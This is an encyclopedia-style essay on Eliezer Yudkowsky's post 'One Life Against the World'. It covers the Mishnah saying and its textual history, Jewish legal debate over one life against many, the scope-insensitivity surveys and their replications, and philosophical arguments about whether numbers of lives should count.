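# "One Life Against the World": Yudkowsky on saving a life and counting lives

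## The saying and Yudkowsky's argument

"One Life Against the World" is a short essay by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on how much more it matters to save many people than to save one. It starts from an old Jewish saying that whoever saves a single life has as good as saved the whole world. Yudkowsky replies that helping one person feels as good as helping everyone, so the feeling doesn't show how many people were helped. He also makes the moral claim that two lives are worth twice as much as one, that the whole world is worth billions of times as much, and that a person who can save more lives has a duty to do so.

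Yudkowsky published the essay on 18 May 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of judgement that he wrote with the economist Robin Hanson and others. He was 27, had taught himself outside school and university, and worked as a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit he had helped to found in 2000. His work there focused on the existential risk from artificial intelligence more capable than people. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

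Four days earlier, Yudkowsky had posted "Scope Insensitivity". Scope insensitivity, also called scope neglect, is the finding that people's concern, or the money they offer, grows far less than the number of lives or animals at stake. Researchers usually measure it in surveys by willingness to pay, the largest sum a person says they would give for a stated result. "One Life Against the World" discusses the same theme as a matter of ethics. In 2008 Yudkowsky summarized the lesson in the slogan "shut up and multiply", meaning that when lives are at stake, people should multiply numbers by probabilities and act on the result, however it feels.

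In 2015 the institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected his blog posts, also known as the Sequences, in a book titled *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The essay is in a part called "Quantified Humanism". In an online edition of the book version, Read the Sequences' *One Life Against the World*, it comes between "Scope Insensitivity" and "The Allais Paradox", a piece about inconsistent choices between gambles. The wording is nearly the same as in the blog post.

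### A warning to witnesses

On the blog, Yudkowsky gave the source of the saying as "The Talmud, Sanhedrin 4:5". Strictly, this is a citation of the Mishnah, the code of Jewish law that rabbis in Palestine compiled in the early third century. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, scholars cite the Mishnah by tractate, chapter and paragraph. Sanhedrin is the tractate on courts. The two Talmuds, the Jerusalem and the Babylonian, each combine the Mishnah with later rabbis' discussion of it. Most people who know the line today probably learned it from Steven Spielberg's film *Schindler's List*.

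The paragraph sets out what a court must tell witnesses before they testify in a trial that may end in an execution. In the translation in Posen Library's *The Admonition to Witnesses in Capital Cases*, the judges first warn the witnesses against supposition and hearsay, even hearsay from a trustworthy man, and tell them to expect cross-examination. The judges then explain that in a case about money a man can atone by paying, but in a capital case the witness answers for the blood of the person wrongly condemned and of all the descendants that person would have had.

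The proof of this is a point of Hebrew grammar. After Cain murders Abel, God tells him that his brother's "bloods" cry out from the ground (Genesis 4:10). Hebrew usually uses the singular, as a professor of Jewish studies points out in PThU's *Whoever destroys a single soul, destroys an entire world* (2023). The rabbis took the plural to mean Abel's blood and that of his unborn descendants.

A second argument comes from Adam. God created one human being and everyone descends from him, so if Adam had died childless there would have been no humanity. Anyone who destroys a single life therefore counts as having destroyed a whole world, and anyone who saves one as having saved a whole world. The rabbis also concluded from the single ancestor that nobody can boast that his father was greater than his neighbour's. They compared God with a human mint, which strikes many identical coins from one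 seal, whereas God stamps every person with Adam's seal and no two are the same. At the end of the warning, the judges remind any witness who would rather not get involved that keeping silent about what he knows is also a sin.

The "world" in the saying originally meant one person's possible descendants, and the saying was meant to make a witness careful about one defendant. Nobody in that situation had to choose between saving one life and saving several.

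The Posen Library's translation includes a phrase missing from Yudkowsky's quotation, which limits the saying to a single life "from Israel". In a 1971 article, the Israeli scholar Ephraim Urbach examined many manuscripts and early printings to find out which wording was older. *The Origins of the Precept "Whoever Saves a Life Saves the World"* (Philologos, 2016) reports his finding that the original had no such limit and that copyists added it later. Urbach's explanation is that Jewish courts in Palestine had no jurisdiction over Gentiles, so the first scribes to write "in Israel" were probably just describing whom the court tried, and later readers took the phrase as a statement about whose life is worth a world.

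Philologos, a pseudonymous language columnist, mentions two Italian manuscripts without the phrase, one from the mid-thirteenth century and one from about 1400 that purports to copy the Mishnah Maimonides owned. Philologos also adds an argument from the Quran that Urbach had not used. Quran 5:32 repeats the saying as something God ordained for the Children of Israel, and applies it to any human being. Much of that chapter attacks Jews and Christians for thinking themselves God's favourites. Philologos argues that if Muhammad had known a version confined to Jewish lives, he would surely have held it against them.

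The limited wording spread through printing. According to Benedict Roth, in The Jewish Chronicle's *How the Talmud's idea of equality got lost*, it first appears in a dated source in a Florence manuscript of the Talmud from the end of the twelfth century. The first two printed editions of the Mishnah lacked it, but Daniel Bomberg's Babylonian Talmud included it, and later printers copied him. PThU assigns "of Israel" to the Jerusalem Talmud and the universal wording to the Babylonian, whereas Roth found that Bomberg's Jerusalem Talmud lacks the phrase. Roth and Urbach agree, however, that the universal wording is older. Only the universal wording suits Yudkowsky's argument, because he counts every life equally.

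### One life against many in Jewish law

Rabbis did argue about numbers of lives, but over other texts. Naḥum Raḳover, a scholar of Jewish law, collected the material in *Mesirot nefesh* (2000), a book on sacrificing the individual to rescue the many. He begins with a question close to Yudkowsky's, whether the number of lives matters at all or whether each person is a world of infinite value, so that there is nothing to add up. The second view is a natural reading of the saying, and it weighs against multiplying the value of a life by the number of lives saved.

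The central case comes from the Tosefta, an early companion to the Mishnah. Heathens surround a group of Jews and threaten to kill them all unless they hand over one person to be killed. The ruling is that all must die rather than surrender anyone, unless the attackers name the person they want. The general Joab did this when he besieged a town and named the rebel Sheba son of Bichri, and the townspeople threw Sheba's head over the wall to him. In the Jerusalem Talmud, Rabbi Yohanan allowed the group to surrender anyone the attackers had named, but Rabbi Shimon ben Lakish allowed it only if that person had already incurred the death penalty. Maimonides agreed with Shimon ben Lakish.

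The Babylonian teacher Rava considered the case of a man ordered to kill someone else or be killed. Rava told him to die, and asked what made him think his blood was redder than the other man's. Abraham Isaac Kook, a leading rabbi of the early twentieth century, used the same reply to explain why five lives should not outweigh one. In Kook's view, the idea that many lives are worth more than one is a common-sense estimate that could be wrong about the particular people involved, and neither a court nor a group may put someone to death on an estimate.

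But Kook still applied the estimate where nobody has to kill or surrender anyone. If a rescuer can reach either one person or several, he thought it right to save the several first. The Chazon Ish, another authority of the same century, considered a harder case, in which an arrow is flying towards a group and a bystander can deflect it, killing one person elsewhere. He suggested, with the words "it may be", that this is allowed, because deflecting an arrow is by nature an act of rescue, while handing a person over is by nature a cruel act of killing.

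Later opinion has mostly remained strict. According to *The Trolley Problem in Judaism*, an article from the Hasidic movement Chabad, the consensus forbids actively killing one person even to save many others. Jachter (2021), in *Self Driving Cars*, cites the rabbi J. David Bleich, who concluded in 2010 that Jewish law would have forbidden shooting down the hijacked plane on its way to the Pentagon on 11 September 2001, although its passengers had only minutes to live. These cases are decided by the kind of act a person would have to commit, and the number of people saved is considered afterwards, if at all. Yudkowsky's examples are all rescues in which nobody has to kill anyone, and in such cases Kook too would have saved the greater number.

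### The argument of the post

Yudkowsky opens by quoting the saying and inviting the reader to enjoy the good feeling of having helped someone: "Feel that warm glow." He then describes feeling it himself. One day, burned out and wasting time on the internet, he left an anonymous blog comment that turned a stranger's whole life around, though he doesn't say how. When he found out, he was euphoric for the rest of that day and into the night, and the feeling had only partly worn off by the next morning. He calls it scary that the euphoria was as strong as that of a major scientific insight, which had been his best guess at what drugs might feel like. He infers that saving one life "probably" feels as good as being the first to understand why the stars shine, and as good as saving the entire world.

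Yudkowsky argues that even if saving one life and saving the world feel the same, they are very different, and he asks anyone who has the choice to save the world. Some readers will find this as obvious as six billion dollars being more than one dollar. He considers three reasons why it might not be obvious to everyone.

Suppose there is a single duty to save what lives you can, and a person either fulfils it or fails to. Someone who pulls one stranger from a river and someone who averts the end of the world have both fulfilled this duty, so neither has done more of what was required.

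Or suppose that personal virtue is what matters, as the Greeks thought. Philosophers now call this view virtue ethics, and it judges people by the character they show, such as their courage or generosity. The person who saves the world, however admirable, is not six billion times as brave or as kind as the person who saves a neighbour. Virtue ethics' usual rival, consequentialism, judges an act by its results alone, so a consequentialist has an obvious reason to care about the difference between one survivor and six billion.

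Or perhaps one life is already worth more than anyone can grasp. If so, the grief people feel at a funeral is a tiny fraction of what the loss deserves, and going from one life to the whole world would change little.

Yudkowsky answers this last thought by granting that a human life has unimaginably high value and adding that two lives are "twice as unimaginably valuable". A quantity can be too large to picture and still be doubled. If one life has value *v*, then *n* lives are worth *n* × *v*, however large *v* is. This is linear value, the view that each further life saved adds the same value as the first. It depends on aggregation, which means adding up benefits or harms to different people to decide which option is better. Yudkowsky then rewrites the saying to fit this view. If saving one life is like saving the world, then saving ten is like saving ten worlds, and saving the actual world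 is like saving an intergalactic civilisation.

Yudkowsky then tells a story in which two deaf children are asleep on a railway track and a train is coming. You can see them but are too far away to help. Yudkowsky, who is close by, drags one child clear, then calmly sips a Diet Pepsi while the train approaches the other. You scream at him to do something. He calls back that he has already saved one child, which puts him "unimaginably" far ahead on points. He will get credit for an unimaginably good deed whether or not he saves the second child, so he has no further motive to act. "Doesn't sound right, does it?" Yudkowsky asks. In the story, he is only taking literally the idea of a value beyond comprehension, and he could just as well say that he has done his duty.

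The post then moves from the track to a philanthropist with $10 million, who could put the money towards curing a rare and spectacularly fatal disease that afflicts only a hundred people in the world. Or he could spend it on research into a less dramatic illness, which 100,000 people have and which kills one in ten of them. Either project is as likely as the other to find a cure. Yudkowsky does not think this choice is any different from the one on the track.

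Yudkowsky leaves the arithmetic to the reader. A cure for the rare disease saves at most 100 people, while a cure for the common one saves 10% of 100,000, or 10,000. If the research succeeds, each life saved therefore costs at least $100,000 in the first case and $1,000 in the second. Because success is uncertain, the two should be compared by expected lives saved, which is the number of lives saved in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, then added together. With a 50% chance of a cure, research on the rare disease saves 50 expected lives and research on the common one saves 5,000. With a 10% chance, the figures are 10 and 1,000. The ratio is 100 to 1 whenever the two cures are equally likely. For the expected lives saved to be equal, the cure for the rare disease would have to be 100 times as likely, for example certain when the other had a 1% chance.

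In the comments under the post, a reader objected that it may be wrong to attach comparable values to human lives at all. Yudkowsky asked him how he would then weigh a 10% chance of saving twenty people against a 90% chance of saving one. The first option saves more lives in expectation, 2 compared with 0.9.

Yudkowsky concludes that when lives are at stake, we have "a duty to maximize, not satisfice". To maximise is to choose the best available option. To satisfice, a word that the economist Herbert Simon brought into the study of decisions in the 1950s, is to stop at an option that is good enough, as the man with the Pepsi does. Yudkowsky says the duty to maximise is as strong as the original duty to save lives. He therefore rejects the view, which plenty of people would hold, that saving two is better than saving one but the second rescue is praiseworthy and optional. Whoever knowingly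 saves one person when they could have saved two has, he writes, "damned themselves as thoroughly as any murderer". Because of the word "knowingly", this judgement applies to a philanthropist who has seen the figures and picks the rare disease anyway, but not to a donor who honestly has the numbers wrong.

The comments also raised the question of what to count. Hanson wrote, in the style of the saying, that whoever saves a person to live another fifty years has as good as saved fifty people for one year each, and that whoever creates a life that would not otherwise have existed has as good as saved someone with a whole lifetime ahead. In his post, Yudkowsky counts only the lives of people who already exist and gives each life equal weight.

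Yudkowsky added an addendum, which became the last paragraph of the book version. In it, he first concedes that spending money to save lives is hard to do well, because the clichéd methods that come to mind first either fail or make things worse. He then passes on a point from Stuart Armstrong, a commenter who was later a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong argued that if we look down on a philanthropist who spends life-saving money inefficiently, then to be consistent we must look down even more on people who could spend money to save lives and do not.

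In his comment, Armstrong also guessed at why this seems the wrong way round. He suggested that people approve of anyone who saves lives because approval encourages others to do the same. If that instinct developed in small tribes, where nobody could save more than a handful of people, admiration never needed to grow with the number saved. Once we correct for that and start to despise the wasteful donor, he argued, we should feel "far, far more" contempt for those who give nothing, a group that unfortunately "probably includes most of us".

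## Surveys and experiments on how people value many lives

Yudkowsky thought that saving one life feels as good as saving the world, partly because of his own euphoria and partly because of surveys he had described in "Scope Insensitivity", posted four days earlier. In those surveys, people offered much the same sum for very different numbers of birds or people. Other researchers have since disputed or repeated several of them. Most of the surveys measured hypothetical offers of money, so they are only indirect evidence about the warm glow of having helped.

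### The surveys Yudkowsky cited

In the best-known survey, three groups of people said how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The first group read that the money would save 2,000 birds, the second 20,000 and the third 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in birds raised the average offer by 10%.

The number of lives at stake made only slightly more difference when the lives were human. When researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, willingness to pay rose about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene varied the number of lives saved by a factor of ten and found no effect. In another experiment, people gave a health programme for Rwandan refugees far more support if the 4,500 people it would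 save were in a camp of 11,000 rather than a camp of 250,000.

Yudkowsky repeated two explanations that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had developed with colleagues. In the first, valuation by prototype, someone who reads about 2,000 birds pictures a single exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, and their emotional response to that image mostly determines how much they offer to pay. Nobody can picture 200,000 birds, so the image is the same whatever the size of the group. The number itself adds only a little, about the same amount for each extra zero. The offer is then roughly *a* + *b* log₁₀ *N*, where *N* is the number at stake, *a* is the amount prompted by the image and *b* is the amount each extra zero adds.

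The second explanation, the purchase of moral satisfaction, is that people pay enough to feel they have done their duty. The amount depends on their personality and finances, not on the birds. The man with the Pepsi, who is satisfied after one rescue, is closer to this explanation. But this explanation predicts no rise at all in what people will pay, so the drinking-water answers fit the first one better.

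### Exxon and the bird study

The bird study came out of the legal fight over the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon expected the authorities to put a price on the damage by contingent valuation, a survey method in which people state what they would pay for a described result. The company hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to examine whether the method worked. They published the bird survey in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992).

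Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, wrote in a foreword to the 2010 reprint that they had prepared the studies "in anticipation of litigation" and kept them simple enough for a judge or jury to follow. He also wrote that Exxon had given them no guidance on what to study, but William Desvousges's preface to the same reprint says that Exxon sent its economists a list of topics that interested it and that Exxon staff commented on all aspects of the research. Still, Desvousges had expected the survey to pass such an easy test, and the result surprised him. The funding is a reason to check the study carefully, but there is no sign that anyone rigged it.

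In 1993 an expert panel of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration mentioned the bird study in its report and called for surveys of this kind to pass a scope test. In a scope test, separate groups put a money value on a smaller and a larger amount of the same thing, and the survey passes only if the group given the larger amount values it more highly.

Richard Carson, an economist who had worked on the State of Alaska's own survey of the spill, thought the bird study was a poor basis for general conclusions. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) pointed out that people had filled in the questionnaire by themselves in Atlanta shopping malls. The questionnaire also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so anyone who thought in percentages saw three similar, fairly small harms.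 The median offer was $25 in all three groups. After trimming the extreme answers, Carson found that the number of birds had some effect on offers, but he conceded that the study supports insensitivity to scope if one trusts a quick survey in a mall.

Two other Exxon-funded surveys look different in Carson's reanalysis. David Schkade and John Payne gave the bird questionnaire to people who talked through their answers aloud, and the median offer rose from $25 to $30 to $50 as the number of birds increased. This is weak evidence, because each group had only about 30 people. The other survey was about wilderness in the Rocky Mountains. Yudkowsky had cited a finding that people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in four western states than to protect one. In the survey Carson reanalysed, people offered an average of $78.90 for all 57, nearly three times the average of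 $28.54 for a single large area with about a tenth of the total acreage.

Carson listed more than 30 comparisons between separate groups in which people were willing to pay significantly more for the larger benefit. By another count from the period, 16 of 22 studies passed a scope test, four failed and two had mixed results. Carson's list included a drinking-water survey by himself and Robert Mitchell, whom Yudkowsky credited for the 600-fold example. A fourfold rise in payment can easily pass a scope test even if it is far from proportional to the increase in benefit.

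Some apparent insensitivity may also be reasonable. Carson mentions a survey in which people valued saving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than saving 75% of them, probably because they did not believe the full plan would work. Californians asked to value higher water levels in Mono Lake offered a lot of money for the first two rises but little for the third, evidently because they had read that it would topple many of the lake's famous mineral towers.

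Researchers later debated whether offers rise enough, not just whether they rise. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, concluded that the great majority of scope tests cannot settle this and that only three studies allowed a judgement. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, replied that the critics had misread their study, which had shown a significant effect.

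A book that BP funded after its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico sorted the studies again into passes, failures and mixed results. Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, objected that the book counted at least one study as a failure even though its abstract reports a pass, and that most of the "mixed" studies pass under certain conditions. Whitehead had himself worked for the State of Florida on its case against BP.

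Economists express the size of the response as a scope elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the offer rises when the quantity rises by 1%. If the elasticity is *e*, multiplying the quantity by *k* multiplies the offer by *k*ᵉ. At an elasticity of 1, the offer rises in proportion to the quantity, and at 0 it doesn't change. At 0.5, people offer about three times as much to save ten times as many lives. Whitehead expects elasticities to lie between zero and one. The elasticity is about 0.02 in the original bird survey, 0.22 in the drinking-water survey and 0.44 in Carson's wilderness comparison, measured in acres. Better surveys have disproved the idea that people ignore number altogether, but offers usually rise far less than in proportion to it.

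### The same lives in a larger camp

The refugee experiment differs from the others because the number of people saved is always 4,500 and only the number at risk changes. In two experiments in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997), people judged that saving a fixed number of lives did more good when fewer lives were at risk. In a third, when a disease had more potential victims, people wanted a treatment to save many more lives before it merited a fixed amount of funding. The paper's term for this effect is psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the senses, since a candle makes less difference in a bright room.

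In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the first two experiments, but not the third, in five rounds with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The second experiment's result held up both times. The effect was about as large as the original in one round and less than half as large in the other, as measured by the usual method, the share of the variation in answers it explained. The first experiment's result failed to hold up all three times and reversed, with people preferring to save the smaller proportion. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including whether people judge the options together or separately. This numbing is real in some set-ups, but an effect that can change direction is poor evidence for a general law about how people value lives.

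### One child against eight

Yudkowsky's worst case was that people's response would fall as the number of lives rose, not just stay flat. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov published an experiment in 2005 in which a little over a hundred students at the Hebrew University read about either one sick child or eight who needed an expensive treatment. Some of the students also received names, ages and a photograph. The single identified child attracted more money than the identified group of eight. If this holds generally, adding victims can reduce the help they get.

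In 2019 another team repeated the experiment online with 2,003 Americans and kept 1,835 after applying exclusion rules set in advance. Participants read that a new drug could save the child or children if someone raised $500,000 soon. They then imagined having just earned $5 and chose how much of it to give. People gave no more to a single identified child than to a group, and in the original design names and pictures made no difference either. In versions the team added with American and Russian children, people gave less to the Russians.

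The $5 limit weakens this result. The average offer was about $3, and roughly 36% of those who read about identified American children gave the full $5, so they could not have given more to a group. Still, the sample was more than 15 times the size of the original, and Kogut and Ritov's effect did not appear. The participants also did not behave as Yudkowsky would want, since they gave about the same for eight children as for one.

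Later studies have also found little support for the related idea that people give more to one identified person than to anonymous victims. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported this effect in 2007. Maier and colleagues repeated their work in 2024 and found no effect, with an estimate of .000 and an upper bound of .003, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. In 2016, a meta-analysis of 41 earlier results by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley had found a weak correlation of .05, which fell to .002 after Maier and colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

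The evidence that one victim attracts more help than many is now weak. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll tried harder than most researchers to produce this effect. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), they ran five studies with 7,996 people, adding pictures, a child's story and an exercise in vivid imagination. These additions often increased distress but never increased donations. In one study, people who read a letter from the parents of a girl who had died of cancer felt worse than people who read general information about a hospital, but offered the hospital less, on average $55.51 against $70.70. This may be partly because nobody could help the girl any more. Still, feelings and offers of money can move in opposite directions, so it is risky to infer one from the other.

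### A brain-scanning experiment

Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, studied brain activity as well as spending decisions in 25 people in Britain in 2019. Before the scan, each participant imagined being a government minister with up to £100,000 to spend on each of 12 flood projects, six at home and six abroad. The projects would save from one person to more than 10,000. Participants were told not to spend money unnecessarily, because other worthy causes could use it.

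Participants allocated an average of £13,175 to save one life in the United Kingdom, but £2,972 per life for five lives, £721 per life for 32, and £7.04 per life for a group of more than 10,000. The total still rose, reaching about £76,000 for the largest British group. Amounts for lives abroad were slightly lower and followed the same pattern, falling from £12,884 for one life to £6.33 per life in the largest group.

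The £100,000 cap makes the most striking comparison, £13,175 for a single life against £7.04 per life in the largest group, hard to interpret. A minister who valued every life at £13,175 would run out of money at the eighth, and one who spent the full £100,000 on the largest group could give only about £9 per person. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler answer that the amount per life was already falling at five and 32 lives, where only two or three of the 25 people chose the maximum. This is a fair reply, but two or three people who give £100,000 for a single life account for £8,000 to £12,000 of the £13,175 average, and they cannot give any more for five. The others still gave well under 32 times as much for 32 lives as for one. The results therefore still support diminishing value per life, but they don't establish its exact size.

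In the scanner, the same people read 200 short headlines adapted from real events, each giving a number of people, a country and a cause of danger. Two seconds later the word "alive" or "dead" appeared. In another 100 trials, mixed in with these, participants might lose credits for a lottery with £50 prizes. When more credits were at risk, activity rose in visual areas and in part of the frontal cortex. When more British lives were at risk, activity did not rise in any region and fell in many, including one at the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes that researchers associate with thinking about other people. For lives abroad, the response in many regions was low for one person, higher for groups of two to 500 and low again above that, although the researchers tested for this pattern only after seeing it in the data.

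Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler interpret the fall for British lives as a collapse of compassion, but some of their other results suggest otherwise. In three regions linked to feeling others' pain, the difference between the responses to "dead" and "alive" grew with the number of victims. Participants also rated the headlines as more negative and allocated more money when more people were involved. Activity in a region involved in social thinking may fall simply because a reader can imagine one flood victim's situation but not that of 10,000. The experiment also did not measure a rescuer's warm glow, since nobody in the scanner saved anyone.

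The participants were also few and unusually alike. Their average age was about 27, and 21 of the 25 said they would vote Green, Labour or Liberal Democrat. The researchers advise caution about the spending results until someone repeats them with more people, and they would like future studies to use real money and no cap.

### What makes people more sensitive to number

In most of these surveys, each person saw only one number. In his foreword to the bird study, Boyle observes that answering such a question is harder than shopping, where people can compare what is on offer. Someone who reads about 20,000 birds has no other number to help them judge whether that is many. According to Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, people who judge one victim and eight side by side typically prefer to help the eight. That preference does not necessarily increase total donations. In an earlier experiment by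 Moche, getting people to think carefully about numbers reduced what they gave to the single victim without increasing what they gave to the many.

In 2013, Christopher Hsee and colleagues proposed a method called unit asking, in which donors first say how much they would give to help one person and then how much they would give to help the whole group. In the first of the five studies from 2024, participants imagined an email from a kindergarten principal who wanted to buy Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. Participants asked only about all 20 children offered $47.09 on average, while those who first named a hypothetical sum for one child offered $89.92 for the 20. The averages were $54.78 and $106.30 in a second study with the same story, and $41.94 and $78.78 in the childhood cancer study. All the donations were imaginary. The method reliably raised offers for a group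 of 20, but this doesn't show that offers rise in proportion to the number of people helped.

Unit asking can also backfire. *The potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity* (Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies in which 3,442 people took the role of policymakers and rated aid projects, including one that would fly medicine for a parasitic disease to remote Congolese villages. In the first two studies, participants who rated a project for a smaller group in one village before rating one for a larger group in another were less motivated to help the larger group than those who had not started with a smaller one. The method worked only in the third study, where participants first considered one person from the group they went on to rate. People seem to scale up their answer only when they see that person as part of the larger group.

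Even people who see several numbers in turn rarely answer in proportion. In a survey of 600 Americans, some said how much it would be worth spending on a regulation that prolonged 10, 100 or 1,000 lives. Their answers generally rose less than tenfold at each step, so the value per life fell. Others said how many lives would justify costs of $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. Their answers also rose less than tenfold at each step, but here that meant the value per life rose. People who valued each further life less than the last would have required more than ten times as many lives to justify ten times the cost. At least some of the shortfall therefore seems to come from how people handle large numbers in surveys, not from how they value lives.

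## Thought experiments and consistency arguments for multiplying lives

The man with the Pepsi does wrong by almost anyone's standards. He has time to pull the second child off the track, at no loss to himself or anyone else. Even people who object to counting lives will condemn him, because the second child needs help just as badly as the first did. But whichever disease the philanthropist picks, people with the other one will die whom he might have saved. Yudkowsky needs a reason to weigh some people against others before he can tell the philanthropist to help the larger group, and the railway case doesn't provide one.

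### When the second rescue costs nothing extra

The railway rescue also requires little sacrifice. In "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017), the philosopher Joe Horton considers a case where saving one person requires a great sacrifice and saving a second requires nothing more. Theron Pummer retells Horton's case in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019). Two children are in mortal danger. You can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save both by sacrificing your arms. Doing nothing seems permissible, because losing your arms is such a great sacrifice. Saving only one seems wrong, because you could save the other without sacrificing anything more. But it then seems to follow that anyone who isn't going to save both should save neither. Horton finds this hard to accept, because it would discourage a person from saving a child.

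Horton argues that a person's duty depends on what they are willing to sacrifice. Someone who is willing to lose their arms to save one child cannot use that loss as an excuse, so they ought to save both children or, failing that, one. Pummer points out that on this view nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever does more than duty requires. The view also seems to require less of a scrooge than of a generous person.

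Pummer keeps both of the original judgements and rejects the step to "save neither". He imagines one button that saves a hundred children and another that saves the same hundred and also another child's foot. Pressing either one drops you into a pit of red-hot coals, where you die in agony. Nobody has to press a button, and it would be wrong to press the first when the second requires the same sacrifice. Still, it would be absurd to tell someone who won't press the second that they must let the hundred die. Pummer concludes that a person who isn't going to do the best thing may do the next best thing or nothing.

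If Pummer is right, Yudkowsky's duty to maximise applies only to people who have decided to make the sacrifice, and a large enough sacrifice stays optional. *Effective altruism for everyone* (Horton and Pummer, 2017) defends a principle of this kind: it is wrong to make a sacrifice to meet one set of claims when the same sacrifice would meet a weightier set. Under this principle, the philanthropist acts wrongly if the claims of 10,000 patients together outweigh the claims of 100, which some philosophers deny.

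### Whether five people outweigh one

The best-known denial that the numbers count is John Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In its central case, as Lawlor describes it in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, you have a life-saving drug that six people need. David needs all of it, and the other five need only a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each person a 50% chance. If someone says that five deaths are worse than one, he asks for whom they are worse. Each of the five would lose one life, as David would, and nobody would suffer five deaths. He thinks it makes sense to add up losses of valuable objects, but he doesn't think we should care about people in that way.

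Taurek also argues from what people in danger are allowed to do for themselves. *Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) restates the argument with a choice between saving one stranger's life and saving another stranger's arm. The owner of the arm would be allowed to save it rather than the other person's life. If a bystander's duty must be the same as the owner's, the bystander isn't obliged to save the life either. That condition is the weak point, because people have some licence to favour their own arms, and a bystander has no such stake in a stranger's arm.

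Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to show that numbers count even if we don't add up people's claims. Suppose there is one stranger on each of two rocks and the tide is rising. Their claims balance, so a rescuer could fairly toss a coin. If a second stranger joins one of them and the rescuer still tosses a coin, the newcomer can complain that his presence made no difference. To count his life as equal to the others, the rescuer has to let it break the tie.

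Taurek can reply that the coin gives the newcomer the same 50% chance as everyone else. Giving each person an equal chance and letting each person tip the balance are different ways of treating people equally, and the tie-breaking argument depends on the second. Scanlon himself later said he had been "under no illusion that I had solved the problem of aggregation", a remark Zhang (2024) quotes in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*.

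Taurek's view has a consistency problem too. Suppose saving Ann is exactly as good as saving Ben, and also as saving both Ben and Carl. Then saving Ben and Carl is no better than saving Ben alone, which is plainly false. A follower of Taurek can avoid the contradiction by saying the options have no ranking, rather than equal value. But *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that the view leads to inconsistent choices and that this is a good reason to reject it.

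If the tie-breaking argument works, it supports the principle that we should save the larger group of strangers when other things are equal and doing so takes no great effort. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Can't Kant Count?*, calls this principle The More the Merrier. Yudkowsky needs nothing stronger for the philanthropist, whose two cures are equally likely. But the principle doesn't imply that two lives are worth twice as much as one, and it doesn't settle which group to save when the larger rescue is less likely to succeed.

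### Shut up and multiply

Yudkowsky took up such cases in January 2008, in a post that the book reprints as *Feeling Moral*. You can save 400 lives for certain, or take a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. The expected number of lives saved is

*E* = *p*₁*n*₁ + *p*₂*n*₂ + …

where *p* is the probability of each outcome and *n* the number saved in it. The first option gives 1 × 400 = 400. The second gives 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 0 = 450. Yudkowsky says that most people choose the first, which he calls foolish.

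He then describes the same options as deaths. Either 100 people die for certain, or there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that 500 do. He says most people then prefer the gamble. He gives no figures, but Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported this reversal in 1981, using a hypothetical disease that threatened 600 people. In their experiment, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but only 22% chose the same option when it was described as 400 people dying.

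Anyone who switches choices is responding to the wording, since the patients' prospects are identical under both descriptions. Yudkowsky advises planners to ignore how the plan feels and "Just shut up and multiply," because a human life is worth far more than a planner's comfort. But the reversal doesn't show which of the two choices is the mistake. A person who chooses to save 400 lives for certain under both descriptions is consistent.

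In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, chooses as if maximizing expected utility. This is the sum *p*₁*u*(*n*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*n*₂) + …, where *p*₁ is the probability of outcome *n*₁ and the utility function *u* gives each outcome a number. Someone with circular preferences is vulnerable to a "money pump", a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave them poorer.

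The theorem guarantees that some function *u* exists, but not that *u*(*n*) = *n*. Suppose *u*(*n*) = ln(1 + *n*), using the natural logarithm, so that each further life adds less than the one before. The certain 400 scores ln 401 = 5.99, and the gamble scores 0.9 × ln 501 = 5.59. A person with this function takes the certain 400 however anyone describes the choice, and a money pump can't exploit them. They would need a 96.4% chance of saving the 500 before they gambled, while someone who values lives linearly would accept anything above 80%. Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility, part 2*, makes the general point that the theory requires people to be consistent but leaves them to decide how much each outcome is worth.

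### Reasons to count every life the same

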